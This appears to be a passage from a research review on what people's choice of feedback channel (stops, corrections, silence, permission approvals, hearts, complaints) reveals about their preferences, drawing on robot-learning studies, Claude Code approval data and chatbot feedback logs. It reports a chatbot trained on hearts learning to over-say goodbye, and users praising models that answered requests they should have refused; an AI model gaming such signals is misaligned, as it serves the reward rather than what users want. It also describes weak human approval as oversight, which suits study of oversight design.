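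Sometimes a user stops the agent and sends no message afterward. These stops fit the meta-choice reading best, but they are also the most likely to be missing from the data. When Baumann and colleagues inspected the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings, one of the most common failures was an interruption that ended the session before the agent had produced anything useful. Their dataset only includes sessions in which users saved work to a shared project, so it misses those in which the user abandoned the agent's output entirely. It therefore probably underrepresents people who stopped an agent because nothing it could do was worth having.

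## Do people choose feedback channels the way the model assumes?

Someone who stops a coding agent and walks away may have decided that nothing it could do was worth having. Whether a learner may conclude this depends on how she came to stop it, and the model of Jeon and colleagues makes four assumptions about that:

- She knows which channels are open to her.
- She can foresee what each one would make the machine do, allowing for her own clumsiness.
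- She compares the channels by those results.
- She reacts to what the machine is doing now.

Nobody has tested all four assumptions together. Recent studies of when people intervene provide the most evidence about the last assumption and the least about the first.

### Reacting to what the machine is doing now

In *Q-OIL*, eight people supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three manipulation tasks. They could take over with a hand controller at any time, and their 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers also trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its value function V*(s), which is higher the closer the arm is to finishing the task from situation s. This let them check, for every takeover, whether the arm's latest action was poor and whether the arm had been making progress.

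The quality of the latest action barely distinguished the takeovers. Compared with the best available action, the arm's actions were about as good where people took over as where they did not. Progress distinguished them better, because takeovers tended to follow a stretch in which V* had levelled off or fallen. *Q-OIL* therefore models the supervisor like this:

P(she intervenes) = α if V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₋ₖ) < δ, and β otherwise.

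Here k is the number of steps she looks back, δ is the progress she expects over that stretch, and α and β are two intervention rates fitted to the data. (This β is unrelated to the reliability β in the Boltzmann formula.) On data kept aside for testing, the model did better than one that reacts to poor actions:

| Warning sign | Present when people intervened | Present at other moments |
|---|---|---|
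| Little recent progress | 61% | 26% |
| Poor latest action | 45% | 32% |

The last column is calculated from each model's reported precision and an intervention rate of about 8%. Stalled progress is still a weak predictor of intervention. When the model predicted an intervention, it was right only 17.5% of the time.

A further test used the model to compare learning algorithms. Four people supervised six algorithms on two simulated tasks, and the researchers ranked the algorithms by their final success rates. Simulated supervisors who followed the progress model produced the same ranking (a Spearman rank correlation of 1.0), while those who reacted to poor actions or intervened at random did not. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because a random ordering of six algorithms would match only once in 720 tries. But the human ranking came from just four people, and a model can rank algorithms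 correctly without being right about most individual interventions.

A bigger problem is that participants were told to step in when they judged the robot's behaviour unsuccessful or its progress insufficient, so the finding partly reflects the instructions. The pattern held for every participant and every task, but people given different instructions, such as to prevent spills, might well react to single actions.

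If supervisors do respond to trends, the moment they intervene is a poor guide to what went wrong. RLIF penalises the step just before a takeover, and MILE compares actions at the current moment, but the arm may have gone wrong many steps earlier. Similarly, a learner that treats the moment of a stop as a deliberate choice wrongly counts the time the supervisor spent waiting for the arm to recover as time when she was content.

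The same figures show that a moment of silence is only weak evidence of progress. In the test data, people intervened at 17.5% of the moments when the model detected a stall and at about 4.6% of the others. An intervention was about 3.8 times as likely when the model detected a stall, but silence was only about 1.16 times as likely when it didn't. Progress in these tasks also meant only getting closer to completion, so a supervisor like these might stay silent while a robot arm carried a tilted mug quickly to the table, even if she disliked the tilt.

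How people correct a machine depends on its record as well as its recent progress. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm onto another course. Left alone, the arm would have succeeded 75% of the time for half the participants and 25% for the rest. One group missed 11.3% of the failures they should have corrected and needlessly corrected 2.0% of the successes. The other group missed 2.8% of the failures and needlessly corrected 9.8% of the successes.

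Wang and colleagues report that people supervising the poor robot missed more failures than people supervising the good one. They had expected the opposite, and suggest that people give a poor robot the benefit of the doubt and hold a good one to a higher standard. But their figures are inconsistent. Someone supervising the poor robot sees 48 attempts that will fail and 16 that will succeed. At the published rates, she leaves about 5.4 of the failures and 15.7 of the successes alone, so failures should make up 26% of her uncorrected attempts. The paper reports 4.1%. If the two groups' labels were swapped, the rates would imply 3.7% for this group and 8.5% for the other, close to the reported 4.1% and 7.1%. In that case, people overlooked more of the good robot's mistakes, as Wang and colleagues had predicted.

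With either labelling, the supervisors' responses depended on more than the current attempt. An uncorrected attempt favoured "heading for success" by about 9 to 1 in one group and 32 to 1 in the other. Silence was much better evidence here than in *Q-OIL*, probably because participants had a clear criterion, the colour of the hole, and a whole attempt in which to apply it. But a learner that applied one group's ratio to the other would be wrong by a factor of more than three.

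### Knowing the controls and foreseeing their effects

Laboratory studies are little evidence of whether people know which feedback channels they have, because participants learn the controls before they start. Wang and colleagues had an experimenter demonstrate a correction and let participants practise, and everyone in *Q-OIL* was already familiar with operating a robot remotely. The owner of a new household robot may not know that its arm will move when pushed. No one appears to have measured how often people overlook a channel because they don't know it exists.

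*Q-OIL* provides more evidence about foresight. It scored each action by comparing the time the arm would need to finish the task after that action with the time it would need after the best one, with 1 being optimal. People's actions averaged 1.91 when they demonstrated the whole task, but 3.16 when they took over from the robot. About 30% of the intervention stretches left the arm further from finishing than before. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

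Some of these actions may have been sensible steps in a different plan, such as gripping the object from the other side. Even so, the corrections often failed to help. Meta-choice accounts for clumsiness only if the person knows she is clumsy. Someone who takes over and does worse than the robot probably expected to do better. In the lava example, an overconfident person would correct the robot when she should have switched it off, and the learner would wrongly conclude that she cares about the goal.

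People also have to predict what the machine will do if they leave it alone, and they get better at this with practice. In the study by Wang and colleagues, participants missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second. Early choices may therefore deserve less weight than later ones.

### What people do when they can choose

Studies that let people choose freely between kinds of feedback are rare, and the best-known robot study is very small. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016), five students trained a robot for supermarket checkout tasks, such as moving a carton of eggs, and two trained another for household chores. They could re-rank the robot's proposed trajectories by clicking on one that was better than its top choice, or they could improve a trajectory themselves, by moving the checkout robot's arm by hand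 or editing the household robot's path on a screen. Each student continued until satisfied.

On average, users gave about three re-rankings and two corrections per task, with more corrections on the harder tasks. *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (2013), an earlier report on the checkout robot, also found that re-ranking was popular for easier tasks. The 2016 paper suggests that clicking to re-rank is easier than adjusting an arm's joints, but that a correction can fix one bad point precisely.

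This fits the idea that people choose a channel by its results. If no trajectory on the list is good, only a correction will get the student what she wants. But that would be true of almost any student, so the switch to corrections is better evidence about the task than about her preferences. The checkout students had similar preferences. When they rated the trajectories they had trained and those of the others on a five-point scale, the average difference was 0.6. Yet the share of re-rankings in each student's feedback ranged from 51% to 68%. The student who gave the most feedback of both kinds had the strictest preferences, but also had trouble with the system at first, so we can't tell from the study which explains the amount of feedback.

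*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger experiment, in which 99 people advised imaginary tourists who were picking mushrooms. For each tourist, participants could choose an instruction (take the spotted red mushroom) or a description (spots are worth one point). Each tourist would visit one patch that the participant could see, then zero, one or three that the participant could not. The experimenters shortened the menu of descriptions so that choosing one would not take much more effort than choosing an instruction.

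Of the 99 participants, 96 used both kinds of advice. They favoured instructions if the tourist would visit only the visible patch, and descriptions if there were more patches to come. The model behind the experiment predicts this. If the tourist will visit H patches in all, the value of some advice u is

U(u) = (1/H) · U_present(u) + (1 − 1/H) · U_future(u),

where U_present is the reward that the tourist will get in the visible patch after hearing u, and U_future is the average reward in an unseen patch. An instruction is ideal for the visible patch but of little use if that mushroom doesn't grow in the next one. A description carries over.

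This is good evidence that people can choose a kind of feedback based on its likely results. But the shift from instructions to descriptions reflected how long the tourist would have to manage alone, not a change in anyone's preferences, because the experimenters had fixed what each mushroom was worth.

Sumers and colleagues built a learner that doesn't know H and estimates it from the kind of advice it receives. An instruction suggests that the adviser was thinking only of the current patch, so the learner generalises from it cautiously. In unseen patches, this learner's average reward was 0.94, compared with 0.79 for a literal learner and 0.83 and 0.91 for two learners that assumed a fixed H.

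This comes close to meta-choice under another name, and it worked with real people. The main difference is that the choice of channel was evidence about how far the advice was meant to apply, which the learner used to improve its estimate of the reward function. In Jeon and colleagues' model, people choose different channels because they want different things, and the mushroom experiment did not test that.

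Participants also regularly chose a true description even when an exaggerated one would have earned the tourist more points. An adviser who cares only about the tourist's score should sometimes exaggerate, for instance by saying that spots are worth two points when they are worth one.

Other experiments assigned the channel. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) reports two of them. In the first, a teacher knew which coloured shapes scored points and had to convey the rule to a partner. Some teachers could only send chat messages and others could only demonstrate. Chat worked better overall, and its advantage grew as the rule became more complex. In the second experiment, some teachers could see which objects scored points but not their colours or shapes. This badly impaired teaching by chat but not by demonstration.

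These experiments show which channel works, but nobody in them chose a channel, so they don't show which one people prefer. They do imply that a sensible teacher would talk when the rule is complicated and demonstrate when her screen leaves out the relevant details, even though she wants the same thing both times. The teacher's skill may matter too. In simulations with artificial agents, *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) found that language held up better than demonstration when the teacher was less competent.

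Metz and colleagues describe feedback as depending on the person's state, including what she knows and how tired she is, and on the states of the interface and the machine. The machine's character may also matter, although *Pack It My Way* (2026), a study of robots that pack people's belongings, notes that earlier work on robot learning did not isolate how the agent handling the feedback affects what users communicate.

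Task complexity, skill and the interface explain the choices in these studies better than preferences do, partly because preferences were fixed or nearly the same for everyone. A fair test would keep the task and the controls constant and vary only what people want, perhaps by paying some participants for speed and others for avoiding spills. No one has run this test, so the size of the effect that meta-choice depends on is unknown.

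The learner can still infer her preferences despite the other influences. If it has information that a task is hard or that a menu is awkward, it can adjust the value of each channel under every hypothesis. Without that information, it may attribute to her preferences a choice that she made because of the menu.

### Acting on the machine or teaching it

Shoes lined up by the door reveal something about what a person likes, even though whoever put them there wasn't trying to tell a robot anything. Someone who hits the off switch also reveals a preference, but she chose the switch to save the carpet rather than to inform the robot. Someone who pushes the robot's arm much further than necessary to make the correction clear is deliberately sending the robot a signal.

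Meta-choice models the person who hits the switch to save the carpet, because it scores each channel by what the robot will do. Jeon and colleagues are not entirely consistent about whether the person must intend to communicate. In a footnote, they limit the idea to behaviour that people use to communicate purposefully with the robot. But in the main text they write that corrections and switching off, the two channels in their experiments, can leak information without that purpose. The formula doesn't require an intention to communicate. Someone who thinks of the switch only as a way to turn the robot off can still compare it with a push, provided she knows what both would do.

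Controlling the robot and teaching it can call for different actions. In the lava example, suppose the person cares mostly about the goal (hypothesis B) and the robot is a literal learner starting from even odds. The better correction, over one lava tile, gives the best result today but slightly lowers the robot's probability for B, to 0.45. The worse correction, over two tiles, raises it to 0.69, because someone who minded lava would be less likely to send the robot that way. She should therefore give the worse correction if she wants to teach the robot that lava matters little to her.

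People do behave differently when they are teaching. *Showing versus Doing* (2026), first published in 2016, compared people who moved through a grid to collect points with people who were showing someone else how the grid worked. The second group visited a wider variety of safe tiles. On average, they also returned 1.38 times to tiles they had already visited, compared with 0.10 times for the first group. Returning to a tile gains no points, but it shows that the tile is safe. A learner that assumed these people were pursuing only the reward could not easily explain the detours.

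### The same inference in language

Listeners routinely draw conclusions from what a speaker could have said but didn't. The philosopher Paul Grice explained that they assume the speaker is cooperative and work out what a helpful speaker would mean. Sumers and colleagues give the example of Alice, who says she ate some of the cookies. This is literally true even if she ate them all, but Bob reasons that she would then have said "all", so he concludes that some are left.

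The rational speech acts model turns this reasoning into probabilities in three steps. A literal listener L₀ uses only the dictionary meaning of an utterance u. A speaker S₁ who knows the true state of the world w tends to choose the words that would make L₀ most confident of the truth. A pragmatic listener L₁ then works backwards from her choice:

- L₀(w | u) is spread evenly over the states in which u is true (if they were equally likely beforehand).
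- S₁(u | w) ∝ L₀(w | u)^β.
- L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) · P(w).

Suppose Bob thinks it equally likely that Alice ate all the cookies or only some. If she ate them all, "all" would make a literal listener certain of the truth, while "some" would leave him 50% confident in it. With β = 1, she says "all" two thirds of the time and "some" one third. If there are cookies left, "some" is her only true option. So when Bob hears "some", the odds that there are cookies left are 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. At β = 3, the probability is 0.90.

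Meta-choice has the same structure, and the correction the person didn't make plays the role of the word "all". The main difference is the person's goal. Alice chooses words to influence what Bob believes, whereas the person at the switch chooses a control to influence what the robot does. The mushroom model lies between the two, since its adviser chooses words to influence what the listener does after believing them.

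In the cookie example, Bob can take three things for granted. He and Alice both know the word "all", it is no harder to say than "some", and she presumably knows how many cookies she ate. If she had taken hers from a tin without checking whether it was empty, Bob could infer nothing about leftovers from her "some". A robot that draws conclusions from a missing correction relies on the same three conditions, but it can't assume that its owner knows she could have pushed the arm, finds pushing easy, and can tell what a push would do.

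### When a learner wrongly expects a lesson

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, examined what happens when a learner gets the person's purpose wrong. They call a person literal if she simply pursues the reward and pedagogic if she is trying to teach. Write H₀ for the literal person and R₀ for the learner that does best with her. H₁ is a pedagogic person, who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and R₁ is the learner that does best with H₁. If U is the payoff that person and learner share, then

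U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first and last steps hold because each learner is the best one for the kind of person it assumes, and the middle step holds because teaching helps R₀ or at least does no harm. The pairing of a learner that assumes teaching with a person who isn't teaching therefore ranks last, whatever the task.

They tested this on data from the earlier experiment on showing and doing. Its 60 participants moved through a grid with a goal worth 10 points and tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own points, while others also earned money for the points of a learner who would see their route. The learner that assumed people were teaching did worst with people who weren't, as the proof predicts.

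Surprisingly, as mentioned earlier, the literal learner also did better than the learner that expected a lesson when people *were* teaching, but the difference was small and not statistically significant. With simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the learner that expected a lesson clearly did better. The problem therefore came from differences between the model and real teachers.

Part of the explanation is that many people didn't teach in the way the model describes. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the participants in the teaching group, while the other 30% looked more like people collecting points. In simulations with this mixture, the accuracy of the learner that expected teaching fell about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. The learner that expected teaching was still more accurate, so real teachers must have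 departed from the model in other ways too. *Show or tell?* reports similar behavior in its second experiment, where 75% of demonstrations earned the highest possible score, so most of the teachers who demonstrated simply did the task well.

A model that predicts people's feedback better may not infer their preferences better. Milli and Dragan prove this with a small example, restated here in terms of channels. Suppose people who mind lava gave two stops and one correction, while people who care about the goal gave two corrections and stayed silent four times. Model 1 matches these frequencies exactly. Model 2 matches the first group but wrongly assumes that the second corrects twice as often as it stays silent. The record is four times as probable under Model 1 as under Model 2, but a learner that starts from even odds assigns all nine acts to the right groups with probability 0.125 using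 Model 1 and 0.148 using Model 2.

The three corrections account for the difference. Two of them came from people who care about the goal, and Model 2 happens to assign a two-thirds probability that a correction came from that group. Model 1 assigns one half, because both groups correct a third of the time. Model 1 does worse only because it starts from even odds, when people who care about the goal supplied six of the nine acts. A learner needs good starting probabilities as well as a good model of how people choose.

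The ranking also applies to meta-choice, with one complication. Let H₀ be a person who picks channels without regard to the outcome, and H₁ a person who picks them by outcome. R₀ is then the literal learner, and R₁ is the learner that uses meta-choice. The worst pairing is R₁ with H₀, which also had the largest errors in the simulated misspecification test.

The middle step doesn't always hold, because it requires that choosing by outcome helps the literal learner. It does if the payoff is how well the robot behaves on this run, but not always if the payoff is what the robot learns. In the lava example, a person with preferences B usually gives the better correction, which moves a literal learner slightly away from the truth. On average, that learner assigns B a probability of 0.53 if she picks her channel by outcome and 0.55 if she picks it at random. The last step doesn't depend on this.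 If a person picks channels without regard to the outcome, a learner can't do better on average by assuming that she picks them by outcome.

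## What do silence and changes of channel mean among users of deployed AI systems?

In most of those experiments, people used controls that someone had just explained to them. Users of AI products work out their own way of supervising them, and some have supervised them hundreds of times. Their logs record how the choice of channel changes with practice, but not what each person wanted.

### From approving to interrupting

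Until August 2026, the coding agent Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default. Users could also turn on full auto-approval and interrupt the agent if something went wrong. According to Anthropic, users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

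A learner that applied meta-choice directly would draw conflicting conclusions, because users seem to care less about what the agent does when they stop checking each action, but more when they interrupt it more often. Anthropic attributes both behaviors to a change in how people supervise. Users who approve every action can refuse a bad one, so they seldom need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run have to step in once it is already working.

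Practice alone could produce the first trend, as an invented example shows. The agent makes one unwanted change per session. Approving each action costs the user 1 point in clicking and waiting, and she catches 90% of unwanted changes that way. Letting the agent run costs no effort, but she catches only 30% of them as a beginner and 55% with experience. A change that she misses costs 4 points if she minds such changes and 1 point if she hardly minds. With β₀ = 1, the channel formula gives:

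| | She minds unwanted changes | She hardly minds |
|---|---|---|
| Value of approving each action | −1.4 | −1.1 |
| Value of letting it run, as a beginner | −2.8 | −0.7 |
| Value of letting it run, with experience | −1.8 | −0.45 |
| Probability of letting it run, as a beginner | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Probability of letting it run, with experience | 0.40 | 0.66 |

A user who minds unwanted changes goes from using auto-approval in 20% of sessions to using it in 40%, roughly as in Anthropic's data, although her preferences stay the same. Suppose a learner observes ten of her later sessions, four of them with auto-approval. It favours "she minds" over "she hardly minds" by 3.9 to 1 if it accounts for how well she can now spot mistakes, but favours "she hardly minds" by 1.3 to 1 if it assumes she is still a beginner.

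The shift toward auto-approval probably doesn't account for the whole rise in interruptions. If each mode had a fixed interruption rate and only auto-approval's share changed, from 20% to 40%, users would have to interrupt 1% of turns under manual approval and 21% under auto-approval to raise the average from 5% to 9%. A gap that wide is possible, but Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks and have a better sense of when to step in.

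Different people may also make up the two ends of the curve, an explanation that, like the others, requires no change in preferences. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Such people may have preferred auto-approval from the start, while many who disliked working with the agent had presumably left.

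The product's default also matters. In February, users had to turn on auto-approval themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on several plans would start in auto mode, in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. Since then, a person in auto mode may not have chosen it. If 60% of people never touch the setting, whatever they want, then finding someone in the default mode can't favour one hypothesis about what she wants over another by more than 1/0.6, or about 1.7 to 1. Silence is limited as evidence in the same way when it is unclear whether the user was paying attention. The limit doesn't apply to someone who goes back to approving actions by hand, because she has to change the setting to do so.

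### Approval by habit

Approval can be as hard to interpret as silence, even though the person has to respond. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading. Its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem approval fatigue.

The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that users approve out of habit. If 3% of the agent's proposed actions were bad, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97%. To tell attention from habit, someone has to know which actions the user should have refused.

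Through a research vendor, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

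If we treat ordinary prompts as harmless, we can estimate from these figures that people approve a harmless action with probability 0.97 and a dangerous one with probability 0.864. An approval then favours "harmless" by 0.97/0.864, or about 1.1 to 1, and a refusal favours "dangerous" by 0.136/0.03, or about 4.5 to 1.

| When the dangerous command appeared | Share who refused it | An approval favours "harmless" by | A refusal favours "dangerous" by |
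|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 13.6% | 1.12 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Early in a session | about 17% | 1.17 to 1 | 5.7 to 1 |
| After 50 or more prompts | about 5% | 1.02 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |

The last column assumes that people refuse 3% of harmless actions throughout. If tired users refuse fewer harmless actions too, a late refusal is stronger evidence than the table shows.

When dangerous actions are rare, an action that a user refuses is still probably not dangerous. If 1 action in 100 is dangerous, a refusal raises the probability of danger from 1% to about 4%, and an approval lowers it only to 0.9%. Most refusals must then have some other reason, such as the action being unnecessary or not what the user had in mind.

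The 97% comes from customers working on their own projects, and the 13.6% comes from paid testers with no stake in the code. That may have made the testers less careful than customers, or they may have been more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. Both figures also come from the product's maker, which published them in an announcement where it argued for replacing the prompts with an automated check. But approval would be weak evidence that a command is harmless even if the figures were far off. If real customers refused half of all dangerous commands, approval would still be only 1.9 times as likely for a harmless command as for a dangerous one. For it to be 10 times as likely, customers would have to refuse more than 90% of dangerous commands.

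These testers also don't fit the Boltzmann formula. With two options, it gives the better one a probability of at least one half, even at β = 0. If refusing was better, no permitted β describes people who refuse 13.6% of the time. Either most of them didn't read the prompt, or refusing wasn't better from their point of view. If everyone who read the command refused it, only about 14% read it. Alternatively, they may have wanted to finish the job in an environment where damage didn't matter to them. The fall from 17% to 5% fits inattention better, since the stakes were no lower late in a session, although different people saw the command early and late.

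Users treat plans quite differently from permission prompts, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. A plan appears less often than a permission prompt, and rejecting it can redirect all the work that follows, so users have more reason to spend time reading it. A learner that assigned the same reliability to every approval would overrate clicks on routine commands or underrate the acceptance of plans.

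Many users have also turned off some or all of the permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and 62% had at some point either bypassed permissions or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. Such a rule can permit far more than the user intended. Anthropic notes that allowing every command that starts Python is in practice almost the same as allowing any command. In Jeon and colleagues' terms, a learner that treats the rule as approval of everything the agent later does under it has the wrong grounding. The user made one decision, perhaps to avoid being asked about a test script, and her silence afterwards gives no further evidence of her preferences.

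### Ratings that hardly anyone gives

Chatbots commonly let users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Researchers often write that 1–3% of users do so, but the figure has little support. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez et al., 2026) takes it from *DRIFT* (Wang, Li et al., 2025), which cites a May 2024 blog post on the website of Nebuly, a company that helps businesses collect and analyse feedback from users of language models. AI Accelerator Institute's 2025 notice for a Nebuly talk, *How to build your own LLM user feedback loop with Nebuly*, gives the share as less than 1%.

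Meta's chatbot lets users attach a heart to a message by holding a finger on it. Using Meta's own data, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. This doesn't contradict the other figures, which count users instead of messages, because someone who rates only one answer in a hundred still counts as a user who rates.

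At such rates, the absence of a rating is almost no evidence of whether an answer pleased the user. Suppose half of all answers please the user, only pleasing answers get hearts, and 0.1% of all answers get one. Then 0.2% of pleasing answers get a heart. The probability of no heart is 0.998 if the answer pleased the user and 1 if it didn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.002.

Meta-choice offers a plausible reason why ratings are rare. In the model, a channel's value depends on what the machine will do next. A thumbs-down normally leaves the user with the same bad answer, whereas a typed correction may get her a better one, so a user who chooses channels by their results should type. People who press the button probably have another purpose, such as expressing thanks or annoyance, which the formula does not account for.

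Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which messages would receive a heart. They labelled each message 1 if it had received one and 0 if it hadn't, and raised the share of hearts in the training data to 10%. The model predicted hearts well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the share of messages to which real users gave hearts. They then used the model, alongside measures of helpfulness and safety, to train two new versions of the chatbot. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the one trained with the larger weight on hearts received 28% more of them.

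It also said goodbye too much. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of its responses, compared with 0.7% of the original model's, and in some conversations it signed off at every turn while the user was still writing. It asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users tend to send hearts as a friendly way to end a conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Users' habit of using this channel when they leave had trained the model to favor goodbyes. As in Milli and Dragan's example, a model can predict people's feedback well and still be wrong about what they want.

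Users who gave a larger share of hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in the second week, even after Han and colleagues controlled for how much each user had used the chatbot that day. But hearts clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, so they are weak evidence of whether someone was happy with, for example, a spreadsheet formula.

### What complaints in the logs are worth

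Typed reactions are much more common. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. In later turns, more than half of the messages contained feedback on the previous answer. Most of this feedback was negative, and it was often implicit, as when a user rephrased the same request.

To see whether this feedback could improve a model, Liu and colleagues collected answers that had drawn a complaint. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than those in the logs, rewrite each answer, either with the complaint in view or from the original request alone. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the rewritten answers. MT-Bench tests a model on 80 short questions written by researchers, and WildBench on longer and more complicated requests from real users. Higher scores are better, and these are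 the results for one of their two sets of logs:

| Training data | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers, rewritten | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Answers that drew complaints, rewritten without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers that drew complaints, rewritten with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

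Using the complaint raised scores on the short questions but lowered them on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unstated wishes follows the requests less closely. In the other set of logs, the complaints again lowered both WildBench scores, and raised only Vicuna's score on MT-Bench.

*DRIFT* relies more on the fact that a user complained than on what the complaint said. Its training method treats the answer that drew the complaint as worse than a fresh answer from the model being trained. On WildBench, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 48.7 to 51.7 and a 14-billion-parameter model's from 55.1 to 58.4. Wang and colleagues present these gains as evidence for the value of real dissatisfaction, but they got similar ones, to 50.9 and 59.3, from a dataset in which GPT-4 had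 scored the answers and no user had complained. Complaints apparently help find weak answers, but other methods work about as well.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Two models revised answers from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. The larger model dealt with the user's objection in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it, and the smaller model did so in 53% and 26%. An AI judge then compared the two revisions in cases where only the one made with feedback had succeeded. It picked the successful revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

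If AI judges overlook improvements of this kind, studies that rely on them will undervalue feedback. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to score both benchmarks, but on MT-Bench it gave higher scores to models trained with complaints, so a general bias against feedback can't fully explain their mixed results. The success rates of Don-Yehiya and colleagues also need some caution, because they come from another AI judge, which checked whether the revision addressed the objection. A model that has read the objection has an advantage on that test. On real conversations, this judge's verdicts agreed only weakly with those of human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

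The filtering step kept only the 47.9% of feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The rest was personal, such as asking for a pasta recipe and then adding that it should be vegan. Personal feedback is noise for someone training a general model, but it may be the most useful evidence in the log for a learner trying to infer one user's preferences.

### Who gives feedback, and who leaves

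Each channel also attracts different people, or the same people in different moods. An AI classifier found dissatisfaction in 12% of the conversations behind *DRIFT* and satisfaction in 5%. Ratings suggest much happier users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) examined about 60,000 cases where someone rated a ChatGPT answer and then wrote another message, and 86% of the ratings were thumbs-up. Differences between the two products and their users may explain part of the gap. But the two kinds of feedback often disagree within ChatGPT too. After a thumbs-down, a classifier was about as likely to label the user's next message satisfied as dissatisfied.

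Praise can come from people whose wishes a developer would not want to serve. Liu and colleagues found that requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both sets of logs. Some of the examples they read showed users praising a model for answering requests it should have refused. Training a learner to treat praise as a sign of what users in general want gives these people extra weight.

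Complaints can badly misrepresent what a group of users wants. In a hypothetical group of 100 users, 70 would like shorter answers and 30 would like more detail. Those who want detail ask for it 20% of the time, because asking gets them what they are missing. Those who want brevity usually just skim, and complain 2% of the time. The learner then receives an average of 6 requests for detail and 1.4 for brevity, and would estimate that four in five users want longer answers, though most want shorter ones. Dividing each count by that group's complaint rate would recover the 30 and the 70, but the logs don't contain those rates, because calculating them requires knowing what the silent users wanted.

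Users who give no feedback may still value a service. The business school INSEAD describes a study of a website that asked visitors for a rating. Those who declined were as likely to upgrade to a paid service as those who gave a rating, and more likely than visitors the site had never asked. Whether visitors gave a rating was a poor guide to whether they valued the service, and the request itself seems to have affected people who ignored it.

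Chang and colleagues tested whether people's behavior while reading helps predict which answers they prefer. They recorded the mouse movements and, through a webcam, the gaze of 59 paid workers who put questions to chatbots. The workers had to judge every answer, so the data aren't limited to people who choose to give feedback. A model given only the text predicted which of two answers a worker preferred 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Adding the mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. That figure is probably a little too high, because Chang and colleagues selected the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the data they then tested the model on. Mouse movements were more useful for long answers, which people have to scroll through. Records like these could at least help distinguish users who read an answer and said nothing from those who never read it.

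Feedback from current users leaves out people who have left. Suppose that 70 of a chatbot's 100 users want shorter answers and 30 want more detail. Each month, half of the users who want shorter answers stop using the chatbot, while everyone who wants more detail stays. The 70 become 35 after one month and about 18 after two. By then, 63% of the remaining users want more detail, so the logs would suggest a growing preference for long answers even though nobody's preference had changed.

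## How can a learner use the choice of channel without overreading it?

A learner can seldom tell from logs alone whether a user chose a channel for its results, out of habit, or because it was the default. It can still give the choice as much weight as its knowledge of the user supports, and try to learn more about her.

### Staying uncertain about β₀

A learner that doesn't know how reliably the person picks the best channel can average over several values of β₀. In the lava example, she presses the switch when she could have corrected the robot. She cares mostly about the lava under hypothesis A and mostly about the goal under hypothesis B. At β₀ = 1 she chooses the switch with probability 0.769 under A and 0.269 under B, and at β₀ = 0 with probability 0.5 under both. If the learner considers the two values of β₀ equally likely, the probabilities become:

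- Under A: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.769 = 0.635.
- Under B: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.269 = 0.385.

The factor from the choice of channel falls from 2.86 to 0.635/0.385, or about 1.65. Together with the factor of 1.36 from the press itself, this gives A a probability of 0.69. That is higher than the literal learner's 0.58 and lower than the 0.80 of a learner that is sure that β₀ = 1.

Averaging matters most when the learner would otherwise assume a high β₀:

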